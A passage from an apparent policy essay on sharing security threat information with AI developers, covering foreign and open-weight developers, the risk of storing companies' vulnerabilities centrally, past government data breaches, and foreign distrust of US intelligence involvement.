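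Foreign developers have a harder problem, because a company under foreign control generally can't get an American facility clearance unless it accepts arrangements that keep its owners away from classified information. CISA could still warn a French developer such as Mistral through France's cyber agency. American officials would probably give Chinese developers nothing, but CISA could directly warn the American companies that run Chinese open-weight models.

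Open-weight developers need to protect their published weights from tampering, though not from theft. An attacker who replaced a popular model with an altered copy could reach everyone who downloaded it. A partnership designed to keep weights secret might overlook this risk, so developers and hosts of open-weight models should help decide what its warnings cover.

Officials can reduce the other advantages by publishing who qualifies for membership, sponsoring clearances for some smaller developers and sending every unclassified warning to all affected companies at once. They should also disregard membership when making decisions about federal contracts. Who gets early access to new models and how far antitrust law limits agreements among members are separate questions.

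### A store of secrets is a target

Information about many companies' weaknesses is more useful to a thief when it is stored in one place. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* similarly argues that when AI companies work with the laboratories responsible for American nuclear weapons, every new partner or cloud connection gives attackers another way in, and they can target the partner with the weakest security. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has already used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect sensitive data.

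CSIS also warns that if a spy who wanted only a company's trade secrets broke into a system connected with nuclear research, American officials might think the target was the nuclear arsenal and respond much more forcefully. CSIS still recommends classifying frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, with stricter security for the partnerships.

In January 2024, hackers broke into a government system that held this kind of information. CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool stored chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. The hackers got in through remote-access software, days after CISA had ordered other agencies to deal with flaws in it. CISA found no evidence that they had taken data, but it warned the plants that the hackers might have had access to it.

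The law behind the chemical programme had lapsed six months before the break-in. Plants no longer had to submit their plans, but CISA still had the old ones. A deadline for deleting them would have protected the plants even after the other defences failed.

Shared information can leak without a break-in. For about two months in 2023, a wrong setting on a DHS intelligence-sharing platform opened restricted reports to people who shouldn't have seen them, including some foreign citizens, according to a 2025 WIRED story.

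Supporters can answer that the secrets exist whether or not companies share them, and that many stop being dangerous because they are shared. This argument supports passing on a software flaw quickly, but it gives little reason to keep a permanent archive of how each lab protects its weights. An agency can often leave those details with the lab and keep only the name of a contact who can provide them. It should split any details it does keep between separate systems and delete them once the threat has passed.

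Foreign distrust is harder to prevent through design. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the administration put two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls in June. According to Axios, this risked discouraging other countries from building their future on American AI. Those buyers would mainly fear losing access. If a lab had close ties to American intelligence, they would also fear spying. The European Union's highest court has already struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance.

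Foreign governments could easily suspect that American spies use the reports made to GOLD EAGLE, which the Pentagon helps run. Western researchers have the same suspicion about China, which since 2021 has required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours.

The United States could reduce some of that suspicion by having a civilian agency receive the reports, banning their use for hacking, and letting an outside auditor check that the ban is followed. It could also warn allied governments about serious flaws at the same time as its own agencies. Some foreign customers would still distrust the arrangement, and a lab that works closely with American intelligence should expect to lose some of their business.
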